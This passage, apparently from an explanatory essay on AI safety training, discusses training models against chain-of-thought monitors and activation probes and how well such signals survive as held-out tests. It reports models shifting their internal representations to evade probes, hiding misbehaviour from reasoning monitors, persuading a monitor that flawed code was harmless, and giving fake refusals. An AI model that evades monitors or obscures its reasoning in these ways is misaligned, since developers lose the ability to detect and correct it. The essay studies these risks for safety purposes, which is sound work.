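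Nanda replied that a model's internal activity offers many possible tests. If training ruins simple detectors, more complex ones or detectors for other concepts might still work. He also thought that outside researchers could easily check whether a technique causes hiding.

Schoen is right that developers need at least one test that training has not compromised. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a model has become safer or learned to hide its misbehavior. As Nanda says, whether training on one signal compromises the others is an empirical question. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only on a model's outputs can make its chain of thought less revealing, in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer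 reinforces the reasoning. Late safety training on answers also carries this risk, but a reward applied throughout training gives both effects more time to develop.

Rohan Subramani doubts that a held-out test is as essential for alignment as it is in ordinary machine learning. In *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he compares developers to parents, who rarely avoid teaching a child to behave well just so they can check the rest of the upbringing. He admits that the analogy is imperfect. Parents also watch their children for years in unplanned situations, which gives them plenty of held-out evidence.

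### Frozen and retrained probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Developers who train a model against one can freeze the probe or keep retraining it as the model changes. In his post, Nanda worried more about retraining, even though he expected it to work better. A model can learn to represent, say, deception in a way that a frozen probe misses, but developers can then train a new probe to find the new representation. If they keep retraining the probe during training, it catches each new representation in turn, until the easiest way left for the model to avoid detection may be a representation that no probe can read. When a commenter questioned this, Nanda answered that retraining the probe puts "much more optimisation pressure" on whether a model can be probed at all.

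*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a direct test. The researchers started with two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that complied with harmful requests. For 50 training steps, the models wrote answers to harmful and harmless requests, and a probe's scores for those answers served as the safety signal. Training adjusted the weights directly to lower these scores, which makes a probe especially easy to evade.

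When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' internal activity had shifted for both harmful and harmless answers, until the activity for harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell much further. In a similar experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe's design.

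The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models and measured how often a probe scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1. The figure was 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models and between 0.85 and 0.90 after training, whether the probe used in training was frozen or updated. Some runs came closer to what Nanda feared by using a completely new probe after every step. In those runs the figure stayed at or above 0.84, though some later layers of the network became harder to read.

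This is good evidence against a blanket ban on training with probes, such as the one Zvi Mowshowitz proposes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). It is weaker evidence about a probe that is active throughout training. Nanda predicted that retraining would eventually defeat probes, and the fake refusals that Liu and colleagues reported took hundreds of steps to appear, far more than the 50 steps here.

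The main check also used labeled answers that the trained models had not written. It shows that the models still distinguished harmful from harmless text internally, but not that a new probe would catch the harmful answers they still gave.

Some of the improvement also came in forms a developer would not want. The models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Much of the other output was broken text, especially from the smaller model.

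A signal can also become less useful as a test without any training on it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer less toxic answers, using a probe to choose the preferred answers in some runs and a text classifier in another. They then measured how well held-out probes detected toxicity, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The held-out probes scored 0.94 after training on one probe's choices, but 0.87 after training on the classifier's. New probes scored only 0.77 on the classifier-trained model.

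Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's preferences favors keeping the features that the probe reads. They ran each method once and call the results noisy, so more runs could change the ranking. The classifier also reduced toxicity more, cutting the share of toxic answers from 23% to 11%, compared with 14% for a single probe.

Capability training can also degrade a probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code, though the training did not use the probe. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Developers who keep a probe in reserve therefore need to refit it before relying on it, whether safety training comes early or late.

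### Which signals to train on and which to reserve

Late safety training also ruins its signal as a test, even if a judge scores the model's answers only in the last 1,000 steps. Safety training throughout ruins more tests only if it uses more signals, such as a different classifier at each stage, or if the longer training also makes the held-out signals less reliable. Under either schedule, developers have to choose which signals to train on and which to hold back for testing.

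Suppose they have two tests like MacDermott's whose mistakes are independent, and that training on a test makes it useless afterward. Suppose also that training on one test raises the base rate from 10% to 30%, and training on both raises it to 50%.

| Use of the two tests | Base rate | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts until a model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve both | 10% | 90% | 11 |
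| Train on one, reserve the other | 30% | 79% | 3 |
| Train on both | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Training on one test and reserving the other lowers confidence by 11 percentage points but needs about a quarter as many attempts. It is probably the best of the three options for a developer who can do only a few full training runs. However, the base rates are invented, and real tests make many of the same mistakes as each other, so a reserved test would usually add less than it does here.

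Subramani points out that the best test to reserve is one whose mistakes overlap least with those of the training signals. It doesn't have to look deeper into the model than those signals do. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a monitor read a model's reasoning, and the model learned to persuade it that a hidden flaw in the model's code was harmless. He takes the results as a sign that a monitor that reads the finished code could still be a useful test.

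Some signals also keep more of their value as tests after training than others do. Subramani cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that training on a chain of thought made it harder to monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. The two conflict, for example, when cheating raises the output's reward but mentioning the cheating lowers the reasoning's reward. Rewarding reasoning for being easy to read may conflict less with other rewards, and so may reduce monitorability less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, other things being equal, developers not train chains of thought to "look nice".

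Developers can also accidentally train on a signal they had reserved for testing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to the oversight signal while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One error went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI made a similar mistake while training GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how the damage could escape notice. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of its chains of thought, and the grader penalizes only those. The penalty would then affect about 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average score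 for how well its reasoning can be monitored stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely.

With a continuous schedule, a safety reward is active at every stage, so this kind of error could happen at any of them. Developers who found one late would have more training to redo.
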